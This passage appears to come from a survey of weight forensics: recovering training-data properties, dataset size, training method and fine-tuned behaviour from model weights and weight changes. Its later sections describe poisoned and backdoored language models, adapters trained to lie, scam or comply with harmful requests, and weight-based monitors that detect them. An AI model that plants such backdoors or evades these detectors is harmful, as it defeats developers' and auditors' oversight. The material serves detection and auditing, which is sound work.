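The weight change then becomes

$$\Delta W = Q_B \, (R_B R_A^{\top}) \, Q_A^{\top}$$

The matrix in brackets, $M$, is only $r \times r$, so its singular value decomposition, $M = \hat{U} \Sigma \hat{V}^{\top}$, takes little compute. The full weight change $\Delta W$ has the same singular values, given by $\Sigma$, and its singular vectors are $U = Q_B \hat{U}$ and $V = Q_A \hat{V}$.

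In the example, the first pair of factors has $R_B = \sqrt{20}$ and $R_A = \sqrt{10}$, so $M = \sqrt{200}$, or about 14.1. The second pair has an $R_B$ ten times larger and an $R_A$ ten times smaller, so $M$ is unchanged. At higher ranks, $M$ can still differ by a rotation after the QR step, and the singular value decomposition removes that difference. Reversing the signs of both vectors in a pair also leaves their product unchanged, so W2T fixes the signs by convention. The whole calculation took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 for decomposing the full matrix.

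W2T turns each singular value and its two vectors into a token. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the tokens within each layer and then across layers. Han, Neri and colleagues tested it on three collections of adapters, asking for attributes of the data behind each one:

| Training data of each adapter | Adapters | Best reader of raw $B$ and $A$ (AUC) | Equivariant reader, GLNet (AUC) | W2T (AUC) |
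| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 photos of one celebrity | 10,177 | 0.61 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| One photo of a bird | 11,788 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| One short text, labelled by emotion | 20,000 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The celebrity attributes included grey hair and wearing a hat. On that collection, W2T and GLNet performed almost equally well, and far better than every reader that ignored the ambiguity. Most of W2T's improvement came from the decomposition. When Han, Neri and colleagues removed it but kept the transformer, performance fell almost to the level of the raw readers.

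The adapters in the first two collections modify Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Only those in the third modify a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and W2T's result there is much closer to chance. This may be partly because each adapter was trained on a single text, so its weight change contained little information.

W2T did far better at predicting accuracy. Han, Neri and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters for the same language model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. W2T predicted an unseen adapter's test score with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for GLNet and 0.77 for the best raw reader. Every adapter had the same task and training data, so the reader only had to learn how well different settings work on ARC-Easy.

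### Estimating the number of training images

The size of a weight change can also reveal how much data produced it. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of one to six images, keeping the other settings fixed. They measured each layer's weight change by the sum of its squared entries:

$$s_F = \sum_{i,j} |\Delta W_{ij}|^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

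Smaller datasets changed the weights more. Salama and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a model that repeatedly sees the same few images fits them more closely and its weights move further.

Their method, DSiRe, keeps the singular values separate instead of adding them up. For each layer of an unknown adapter, it finds the reference adapter with the most similar singular values and counts that adapter's dataset size as the layer's vote. It then predicts the size with the most votes. The last column below gives the average error from always guessing the same size, using the best such guess for each row.

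| Possible numbers of images | Correct | Average error | Error of a constant guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69% | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86% | 1.48 | 14.8 |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 92% | 41.8 | 290 |

These are good results, but DSiRe could choose only from the sizes listed. If the true number were 25, it would have to pick one of those, and the table doesn't show how well it would do. The sum of squares alone was nearly as accurate in the first two ranges, with 65% and 85% correct.

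DSiRe needed only 90 reference adapters for each of the first two ranges, far fewer than the other readers needed. Even with reference adapters from a single image collection, its accuracy in the middle range was about 80%. Changes to the training recipe reduced accuracy: in the middle range, using random seeds lowered it by about 4 percentage points, and adding mirror images of the training photos lowered it from 86% to 60%. A higher learning rate would probably also make the weight change larger, so an investigator who didn't know the learning rate could mistake a large dataset for a small one. When the test was repeated on Stable Diffusion 2, a separately trained base model, accuracy was 77%.

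### Unfamiliar labels, recipes and architectures

A classifier can give only the answers it learned from its reference models. If Eilertsen and colleagues' dataset classifier received a network trained on X-rays, it would still pick one of its five datasets. Suri and Evans make the same point about property inference, where the investigator doesn't need to know the true training distribution but must have hypotheses worth testing. The method is better suited to choosing between a few known candidates than to discovering what an unknown dataset contained.

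The reference models must also resemble the target model. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) describes the standard approach as giving them the same architecture and training parameters as the target. Berthold adds that earlier studies often assumed the investigator had data very similar to the target's, which may be unrealistic. These conditions are hardest to meet for a frontier model trained from scratch, because even one faithful reference model would cost about as much as the original, and the classifier may need hundreds or thousands of them.

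A change of architecture can stop a reader from working at all. Eilertsen and colleagues' whole-network reader has 92,868 inputs, so it can't take a network of another size. Readers that work on pieces of a network, such as SANE, avoid this problem. W2T assumes a fixed base model and a fixed set of adapted layers. When Han, Neri and colleagues trained it on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on adapters for version 1.5, its AUC on celebrity attributes was 0.892, almost the same as for a reader trained on version 1.5. But the two versions are closely related and share an architecture, so this result is little evidence of how well W2T would transfer to a different model family.

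W2T did less well on new tasks. Han, Neri and colleagues trained it to predict scores on ARC-Easy, then used it to search a pool of adapters for those trained on the same task as a given example. It averaged 0.66 over four tasks it had not seen in training, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top ten. For adapters trained on maths problems, it scored only 0.25, while directly comparing the raw weights scored 0.33.

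The tests have also used small networks. The networks in SANE's main collections have at most about 12 million weights, though Schürholt and colleagues also demonstrated it on networks as large as ResNet-101, an image classifier with a little over 40 million. W2T read only the adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, not the model's own weights, which number about 3 billion. With rank 8 and two adapted matrices per layer, each adapter has roughly 2.3 million numbers. The leaked miqu-1-70b has about 70 billion weights, well over a thousand times as many as ResNet-101.

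Some work on property inference for language models uses outputs instead of weights. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on medical conversations and tried to recover facts such as patient demographics and how common a disease was in the data. One method prompts the model to generate text and estimates the property from it. The other compares word frequencies with those of reference models. Both succeeded on several language models. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), by the same team, describes how a developer can interfere with such methods through further training, which shifts the model's outputs towards a ratio the developer chooses without changing the original training data. An investigator who relied on the outputs could then recover that ratio instead of the true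 one.

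## Asking general-purpose language models to read raw weights

A general-purpose language model, unlike a meta-classifier, needs no reference models and can answer in free-form text. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what each network had learned to do. Astra had no special training for this, unlike the language model in *Weight Oracles* (2026), which was trained on other networks' weights, or the adapters that make a model describe its own fine-tuning.

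### Recognising a game from the first layer

Takehi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four networks to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 by 10 grid. Each network had 17,253 weights. Astra was told that the network played a game on this grid and was asked which one. It named all four games correctly without tools or a list of candidates, with 99% confidence for Breakout.

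The prompt also said what each input meant. Every grid cell had five inputs, including one for the player's piece, one for moving objects and one for rewards. That makes 500 inputs with 32 weights each, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to a labelled place on the board. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned them into a picture with three lines of code. For each input $i$, the code computes the size of its weights,

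$$n_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} W_{ij}^2}$$

and the picture shows that number at the input's place on the grid. Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is easy to make out. Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the four games from these pictures.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) attributes the pictures to untrained weights. If the player's piece never enters a cell, the weights for that input keep their small starting values, like the input embeddings of unused tokens. The team, from the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the test three times per network with both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and each model got 12 out of 12. When the team shuffled the weights within each array, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the correct answers depended on the weights.

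Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that were not in the original test, and found that Astra could read a game's layout much better than its rules. One was Whac-A-Mole, which Astra named in all three runs, placing the nine holes correctly. A network with less training used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it said the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to choose the "do nothing" action to hit it. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the moving hazards but never identified the ship as their source, and it called the game Frogger every time.

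A single attempt can make a model look better than it is. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave a small open model the original prompts for Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man, and it named all three games. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 132 times on the four games, it was right only 50 times (38%). That was still better than its result on shuffled weights, where it was right 17 times out of 116 (15%).

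### Kundu's replication

Takehi and colleagues made one to four attempts at most tasks and did not say how they graded the answers. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the reading tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks, usually with three to five attempts for each.

Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment's first call to the model. Claude got credit for an Atari game only if it named that game in at least three of five attempts on the right network and in no more than five of the 15 attempts on the other three networks. The second condition stops a model that always answers "Breakout" from getting credit for Breakout. Only the final answer counted, and "Pac-Man" was wrong for Ms. Pac-Man, which is a different game. The rules did not cover the design of the experiments, and Kundu did not deposit the rules with a third party.

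For the main controls, Kundu mixed in ten untrained networks and allowed "untrained" as an answer in every prompt in those tests. Claude recognised all ten, often from the scale of the weights. By default, PyTorch, which Kundu used, draws a layer's starting weights from between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, so no weight in an untrained layer with eight inputs is larger than 0.354 in magnitude.

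For the other control, Kundu made permuted copies by reordering the hidden units, which doesn't change the function a network computes. On the Atari games, Claude named 6 of 8 permuted copies correctly, compared with 14 of 20 originals. Kundu concluded that this control was almost trivial, because Claude works through a network input by input, and reordering the hidden units leaves the same set of weights attached to each input.

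| Task | Weights per network (Astra's; Claude's) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253; 13,586 | 4/4 | 14/20 attempts, 3 of 4 games |
| Name the shape a diffusion model draws | 23,824; 28,000 | 3/3 | 9/15 attempts |
| Name the language of a character model | 7.2 million; 7.1 million | 6/6 attempts | 5/15 attempts, "English" every time |
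| Find the copying heads in the same models | 7.2 million; 7.1 million | exact in 3/3 models | strongest head found in 15/15 runs, often with extras |
| Pick the sycophantic Gemma model from weights | 270 million for both | 0/4 attempts | 6/6 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million for both | 3/3 pairs | 6/6 attempts, 3/3 pairs |

These results don't show which of the two models reads weights better, because the networks and setups differ. For example, Kundu's Atari networks took the console's 128 bytes of memory as input. Those bytes have no spatial layout, so there was no picture of the board to find.

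The diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, drew circles, squares or triangles. Astra named all three shapes but drew them as outlines instead of filled shapes. Claude did well on squares and triangles, but it described handwritten digits in all seven attempts on the circle model, including those on permuted copies. Claude still scored one point out of five in the main attempts under Kundu's rules, because one description of a digit mentioned a ring.

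Kundu trained three character models, which predict text one character at a time, with one each for Python code, romanised Japanese and English. As in the original study, Claude got only the middle layers, with nothing to show which character was which. It answered "English" in all 15 runs. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra gave its six correct answers with confidences of only 0.48 to 0.62 among three candidates.

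Claude did much better at finding the copying heads. An attention head is a part of a language model that brings in information from earlier in the text, and a copying head continues repeated sequences. If "AB" appeared earlier and the text now reaches another "A", the head helps the model predict "B". Kundu identified these heads by running the full models on repeated random characters. Claude could multiply weight matrices in Python but could not run the model. In every run, each head Claude named had a higher measured score than every head it left out. Claude used a method that Elhage and colleagues had published in 2021, which the prompt did not mention.

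Astra had access to Python for these models too. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the original study's claim about "just looking at the raw weights" does not describe any of its experiments on language models. Among the reading tasks, it describes only the games and shapes.

For the last task, Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly and the other to agree with whatever answer the user suggested. From the weights, Claude found that some late attention heads copied answer labels such as "A" or "3" much more strongly in one model than in the other, and it correctly identified that model as the sycophantic one. Kundu had supplied the embedding table and vocabulary, which made this calculation possible, and it is unclear whether Astra had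 them. Claude also named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the result is closer to three correct choices out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The method also compares two models, and an investigator examining a suspicious model will rarely have a matching one trained to answer correctly.

### One success and one failure

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken up across a busy road. The Atari networks in Kundu's study chose among 18 joystick actions, six of which include "up", alone or combined with left, right or the fire button. The last layer adds a constant, the bias, to each action's score. Claude pointed out that all six "up" actions had positive biases: 0.116, 0.106, 0.076, 0.093, 0.126 and 0.102.

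These numbers are all small. During training, such a network picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so a bias of 0.116 makes an action only about 12% more likely than it would be with no bias. But a preference for every version of "up", whatever is on the screen, makes sense in a game about crossing a road. Claude named Freeway in all five attempts and for both permuted copies.

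The failure came from an experiment on standard control tasks. CartPole, in which a network balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, has four inputs and two actions. LunarLander, in which the network lands a spacecraft, has eight inputs and four actions. To stop a network's shape from revealing its task, Kundu gave every network eight inputs and four actions, with unused inputs always set to zero. Kundu admits this was a design error, because it gave every network the shape of LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in all seven attempts on CartPole and in 26 of 28 attempts across the four tasks.

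The CartPole weights contained evidence against this answer. Kundu had made actions 0 and 2 push the cart one way and actions 1 and 3 push it the other way, so the network learned to give the two actions in each pair nearly equal scores. Claude mentioned the pairs in every CartPole run but explained them as LunarLander's two side engines.

Kundu tried again with ten inputs and five actions. Another benchmark happens to have that shape, and Claude named it in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, Claude mentioned padding or unused inputs and answered correctly. In one of these, it noted that an unused input gets no gradient, so its weights should still have their starting pattern. It counted six inputs whose weights had changed and correctly answered Acrobot, which has six inputs.

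### Structure and expectation

Kundu concludes that Claude can read structure from weights, such as which inputs matter and which heads copy, but that its answers about training data mostly follow its prior expectations. For example, Claude estimated how many characters each of the character models used, getting about 75 to 100 for Python and 26 to 38 for the other two. These estimates were useful evidence, but Claude decided that they all fitted English and never raised romanised Japanese as a possibility in its answers.

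Prior knowledge can also supply part of a correct answer. For the Breakout network, Claude picked out the bytes of console memory with the largest weights, and Kundu's calculation confirmed the choice. Claude then recalled that byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position, a fact given in published notes on the game. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but could not recall a matching memory map, and it got the game wrong every time.

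*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* renumbered the outputs of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photos. Outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 usually stand for vehicles and the rest for animals. After the vehicles moved to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, Claude Opus 5.5 still grouped those four together, but it named them according to the usual order and so mistook the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse.

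In the same study, Claude correctly inferred that one model's training had stopped after about three updates. One type of layer keeps a running variance that starts at 1 and retains 90% of its old value at each update, and Claude saw values near $0.9^3 = 0.729$. An investigator could check that inference directly. Claude can go wrong when the answer needs more interpretation, as it did with the study's classifier of satellite images. The classifier was 99.57% accurate, but Claude described its training data as animal photos, with 70% confidence, and took the output for trees to be "frog".

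Stated confidence was a good guide on Kundu's Atari games, averaging 0.71 for correct answers and 0.23 for wrong ones. But in the first control-task experiment, it averaged about 0.82 for wrong answers, no lower than for correct ones. For the shapes, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.6 whether the answer was right or wrong. An investigator with an unknown network can't tell which case applies, and high confidence may mean only that the network has the same shape as a well-known one. Instead of relying on confidence, it would be better to ask which weights support an answer, check them, and see whether the answer changes when the outputs are reordered.

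### From small networks to language models

Developers rarely publish the size of closed frontier models, but the open model gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights, more than eight million times as many as one of Kundu's Atari networks. Even in Kundu's most compact text format, which uses about 2.6 tokens per weight, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 300 billion tokens, far too many for a prompt. Accuracy may also fall long before a network reaches that size. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but those of 3,457 less well. The larger game networks in the original study were probably easier to read because their inputs were labelled.

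A language model can still inspect selected parts of a large file. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models as plain text, 190 million weights each, and said that one model was poisoned. The poisoned model had learned to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could open the files but not run code. When the poisoned examples had been present throughout training, it picked the right model in all 10 runs. It based its choice on several rarely used tokens whose embeddings had been trained in one model but not in the other. Goworek and colleagues think these embeddings were trained because the gibberish included tokens from the whole vocabulary.

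When the poisoning came from later fine-tuning, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Astra also compared pairs of adapters for another small model. In each pair, one adapter was harmless and the other made the model lie or run a scam. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. For adapters with hidden backdoors, its two scores were 13 and 17 out of 32, no better than guessing. Even when it chose correctly, Astra never found a trigger or described what the malicious training had taught the model to do.

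## Identifying the training method and target behaviour from the weight change

GPT-6 Astra chose what to examine in each adapter, and its success varied with the kind of adapter. Other researchers decide in advance which few numbers to compute from the weight change, $\Delta W$, then test whether those numbers differ between training methods or between models trained towards different behaviours.

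### Spectral features

Most of these numbers are spectral features, i.e. quantities computed from the singular values and vectors. Suppose a weight change has two singular values, 3 and 1. Its overall size is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}$, or about 3.16. The stable rank compares the sum of the squares with the largest square:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{9 + 1}{9} \approx 1.11$$

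The effective rank first turns the singular values into shares of their total, here $p_1 = 0.75$ and $p_2 = 0.25$, and then takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right) = e^{0.562} \approx 1.75$$

Both measures would be 2 if the singular values were equal, and 1 if the second were zero. The stable rank is lower in this example because squaring gives more weight to the largest value. A low value on either means the weight change acts mostly along one direction.

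The singular values of a weight change don't depend on its direction, so two fine-tunes with opposite aims could both have singular values of 3 and 1. Some researchers therefore add direction features, such as the cosine similarity between the top singular vector of the unknown weight change and that of a reference model. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

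### Telling SFT, DPO and RL apart

Many developers train a base model with SFT, then DPO, then RL, and a few publish a checkpoint after each stage. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) used such checkpoints to measure how each stage changed the weights of Olmo-3-7B and several other open models.

One measurement was the size of the weight change relative to the size of the starting weights. The other, which Shiromani calls leverage, compares the effect of the weight change with the effect of random changes of the same size:

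$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^{\top} F \Delta}{\mathbb{E}[r^{\top} F r]}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the whole weight change as one long list, $r$ is a random list of the same size, and the matrix $F$ measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's next-token predictions. A leverage of 1 means training altered the predictions no more than random noise would have. Calculating $F$'s effect requires running the model on sample text, so leverage cannot be calculated from the weights alone.

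| Stage | Size of weight change | Leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late pretraining | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RL applied directly to the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | roughly 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

In these releases, SFT is easy to distinguish from DPO and RL because it moved the weights at least a hundred times further. DPO and RL overlap with each other on both measures.

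Even the gap between SFT and the rest may come from the recipes developers happen to use. Shiromani also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by SFT and DPO under matched settings. Leverage fell as training moved the weights further, and when both methods had moved them by about 0.1%, DPO's leverage was only two to four times SFT's. An SFT run with a low learning rate can therefore move the weights as little as a typical DPO stage does, with leverage not much lower.

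Two DPO recipes can differ in leverage by more than that. When Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B with its published recipe, the leverage was 1,447 and 1,504, close to the released model's 1,452. A plainer DPO recipe from the same starting checkpoint gave about a fifth of the leverage at the same distance. Most of the gap came from the released recipe's variant of the DPO loss combined with its larger batches. An investigator who doesn't know these details would struggle to infer the training method from the leverage.

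### Unchanged weights and rounding

A simpler possible signature of RL is the share of weights it leaves unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured this share by comparing released models before and after training. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still shared 86% of its weights with its base model after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

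Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO and several related methods as RL, so their result doesn't distinguish DPO from other RL methods. Training left 81.4% and 95.2% of the weights unchanged in the two DPO models in their table, and 68.5% and 86% in the two models trained with GRPO, a common RL algorithm. They found the same pattern in a form of SFT that trains a model on the best of its own answers. They attribute this to training on text that is close to what the model would already write. The rank of the weight changes doesn't distinguish the methods either. The changes they measured used over 99% of the available rank, so they were sparse but not confined to a few directions.

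Other researchers suspect that much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a compact format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.0000005, the common Adam optimiser changes a weight by roughly 0.0000005 per step. If the training program keeps the weights in bf16, a weight of 0.02 never changes, because every step rounds back to the old value. Many programs avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights during training, so that small steps can add up. But if their total is less than half the gap, about 0.00006, the change disappears when the developer saves the final model in bf16.

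Shiromani demonstrated both effects. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B entirely in bf16 left 99% of the weights unchanged at the lowest learning rate, about 90% at ten times that rate, and 36% to 46% at a hundred times. This happened under both SFT and DPO. In the two repeats of OLMo-2-1B's DPO stage, which kept a more precise copy of the weights during training, rounding the finished model to bf16 made 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights identical to the starting ones. The released model's figure is also 47.9%, so rounding for storage can account for it alone.

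Mukherjee and colleagues reported that separate RL runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights. The overlap was about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the base model contains a subnetwork suited to RL. Rounding could also produce some of the overlap, because small weights have smaller gaps between representable values and so can change more easily in every run, but nobody has shown that it accounts for all of it.

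Under either explanation, if most of a model's weights match the base model's, training probably moved them very little. Such small changes are typical of DPO and RL, but SFT at a low learning rate can also produce them.

### Signatures that several methods share

The direction of a weight change might seem more promising than its size. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, explain why part of it is nearly the same whatever the training method. For a matrix that multiplies an input $a_t$ at each token $t$, the gradient is

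$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t \, a_t^{\top}$$

where $\delta_t$ measures how the loss responds to the matrix's output at that token. Only $\delta_t$ depends directly on the loss function. The inputs $a_t$ come from the model and the text, and in a language model they cluster along a few dominant directions. The input side of the weight change therefore tends to follow those directions under SFT, DPO or any other loss.

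Ruscio and Thompson tested this on the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token gives to earlier ones. They ran the base model on ordinary text to find its 50 strongest input directions, then measured what share of the weight change fell along them. Across 14 pairs of released models, this share averaged 2.08 times that of a randomly oriented change. They also trained copies of one checkpoint of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in three ways. The ratio was 3.52 after SFT, 3.74 after DPO and 6.91 after more ordinary pretraining. Over a late stretch of Pythia's original pretraining, it was 3.30. The gap between SFT and DPO was consistent over three seeds but much smaller than the range among the released models, which ran from 1.22 to 3.14. They conclude that the pattern marks a late stage of training and not a particular objective.

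A pattern that was there before training can also be mistaken for a product of it. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, studied which internal features of Qwen3-1.7B are active together in two of its layers, treating these links as connections between features. In the base model, before any RL, the top 1% of features already had 42.7% of the total connection weight, and the RL-trained model was at the same level. Researchers who studied only single checkpoints have taken this concentration as a signature of RL.

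Chen and colleagues repeated each training recipe with new random seeds to measure how much the result varies by chance. Their method uses activations, so it requires running the model, but the same check would be useful for weights. On a scale where 0 means identical, the SFT models were about 0.06 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. Within the DPO group, and within the group given a little RL, the models were about as far from each other as from the base model. After 29 steps, every SFT model had moved further than every DPO model. If the two recipes were interchangeable, two groups of four would separate completely like this at most one time in 35. This is decent evidence that these two recipes differ, though another DPO recipe might well give different distances.

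No published test shows that an investigator can reliably tell whether SFT, DPO or RL produced an unfamiliar model. Large weight changes point towards SFT, but small ones are consistent with all three. Even if an investigator could reliably detect RL, that alone would not reveal what reward was used.

### Inferring the optimiser

Eilertsen and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier could often tell from a small image classifier's weights which optimiser had been used to train it. In an April lecture, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson (2026) described optimiser inference as "not yet researched", which is true of large language models.

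There are few plausible candidates for a language model's pretraining optimiser. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveyed the 28 language models with the highest scores on one well-known index. Every pretraining optimiser that the developers had disclosed was a variant of Adam or of Muon, a newer method.

Finlayson suggests looking for Muon through the singular values. Muon replaces each matrix of gradients $G$ with

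$$G \, (G^{\top} G)^{-1/2}$$

which sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. A gradient with singular values 3 and 1 becomes an update with singular values 1 and 1, and its stable rank rises from 1.11 to 2. If thousands of such updates add up, the finished weights should have more even singular values than Adam would leave.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that a model pretrained with Muon had a higher stable rank than one pretrained with AdamW, a common version of Adam. The optimisers in that comparison were already known, and nobody has yet shown that stable rank can identify the optimiser of an unknown model. Such a test would use the finished weights rather than a weight change, so it would not need a base model. But the architecture, the length of training and the strength of weight decay might also affect stable rank, so the test would need reference models.

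### Singular vectors as traces of new behaviour

Questions about target behaviour have had clearer answers. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from what a weight change does to a layer's output. For an input $x$, it adds

$$\Delta W x = \sum_k \sigma_k \, (v_k^{\top} x) \, u_k$$

If one singular value is much larger than the rest, the change mostly pushes the output along a single direction, $u_1$, most strongly when the input resembles $v_1$. Zhong and Raghunathan propose that the top few directions correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning.

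The detector gets the directions from the weights, but it also has to run the model to monitor how closely the activations align with each direction. Unusual alignment suggests that a new behaviour is in use. This helps detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger, because the investigator doesn't need to know the trigger or have similar data.

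*Watch the Weights* reports a method that stops up to 100% of attempts to use a backdoor, with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. It fully neutralised the backdoor in 9 of 13 models. In models that had undergone unlearning, i.e. further training to remove knowledge of a topic, it recognised questions on the removed topic with up to 95.42% accuracy.

Zhong and Raghunathan then looked for unknown behaviours in three popular chat models, from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They found signs of fine-tuning on marketing strategies and on writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. These findings are closer than the others to what an investigator wants from an unfamiliar model, but they are examples without an error rate. In their summary, *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan call the method coarse. It assumes that each behaviour has its own singular vector, and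 it can't separate behaviours that share one.

### Perfect scores on 38 adapters

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried to identify the target behaviour without running the model. The study used 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, most of them in four groups:

| Group | Adapters | How Paul made them |
| --- | --- | --- |
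| Healthy | 10 | SFT on good answers, with various seeds |
| Less harmless | 8 | DPO with the preferences about harm reversed |
| Less helpful | 6 | DPO with the preferences about helpfulness reversed |
| Steered | 10 | a direction found in the activations, written into the adapter without training |

For every adapted matrix, Paul calculated the size of the weight change, its stable and effective rank, and the cosine similarity between its top singular vectors and those of an average healthy adapter. A simple linear classifier using all these measurements separated healthy adapters from the rest with an AUC of 1.00. It also scored 1.00 when separating any two of these four groups: healthy adapters, less harmless adapters, less helpful adapters, and steered adapters that target refusal.

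The direction features mattered most. The size of the weight change mainly reflected how long Paul had trained an adapter, and in a pilot study it did worse than chance at telling the two DPO groups apart, with an AUC of 0.275.

The perfect scores are less impressive because the adapters within each group were so similar. All the newly made DPO adapters used the same random seed, settings and number of training examples (200), and within a group they differed mainly in the number of steps, from 50 to 2,000. An adapter trained for 300 steps is likely to be close to one trained for 150 steps on the same examples from the same starting point. Paul split the adapters at random into training and test sets, so the classifier was probably tested on adapters very similar to those it was trained on.

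The two DPO groups shared a seed, so the seed alone can't explain the difference between them, but sharing it removed most of the random variation that would normally make groups overlap. The data could explain the difference. One group was trained on the harmlessness slice of a preference dataset and the other on the helpfulness slice, so the classifier may have detected the subject of the prompts rather than the reversed preferences. Adapters trained on the same prompts without reversing the preferences would have settled this, but the study had none. The healthy adapters differed from the DPO adapters in method and seeds as well as behaviour, so the classifier had even more ways to tell them apart.

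The test sets also had only two to five adapters per class. The hardest comparison, between the two DPO groups, had five test adapters in total. If three came from one group and two from the other, a random ordering would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Features from the value matrices alone gave an AUC of 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.00.

When Paul trained the classifier on DPO adapters and tested it on steered ones, the AUC fell to 0.00 because every steered adapter got a lower "drift" score than every DPO adapter. Paul concludes that a monitor would need separate calibration for each training method. However, the steered adapters made the model produce incoherent text at every strength Paul tried, so the result can't show how the classifier would treat a working adapter made by some other method.

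Paul's behavioural tests provide some independent support. The less harmless adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones, and compliance rose with the number of training steps. Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. As Paul notes, this mostly reflects the difference between the healthy and DPO groups, so the correlation is weak evidence that the score measures how harmful a particular DPO adapter is.

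### Placing a model between known references

The best way to rule out the subject of the prompts as an explanation for the weight change is to train reference models on the same prompts with opposite answers. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* does something similar by fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. The difference between their weights gives a direction for the behaviour, which researchers can use to monitor a model's weights during training.

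Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this kind of comparison in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. Their method, TRACE, estimates how strongly SFT has pushed a model towards complying with harmful requests. Given the base model, the investigator fine-tunes one set of reference models to comply with harmful requests, another to refuse them, and a third to do harmless tasks such as maths and coding.

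TRACE treats each weight change as one long list of numbers, and averages the lists within each set to get a prototype. Call the prototype for harmful compliance $\mu_C$. The other two, for refusal and harmless tasks, combine with equal weight into a single non-harmful prototype:

$$\mu_N = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_S + \mu_B)$$

The unknown model's weight change, $x$, won't match either prototype exactly. TRACE looks for the mixture of the two that comes closest, without allowing negative amounts:

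$$\min_{\gamma_C, \, \gamma_N \ge 0} \; \| x - \gamma_C \mu_C - \gamma_N \mu_N \|^2$$

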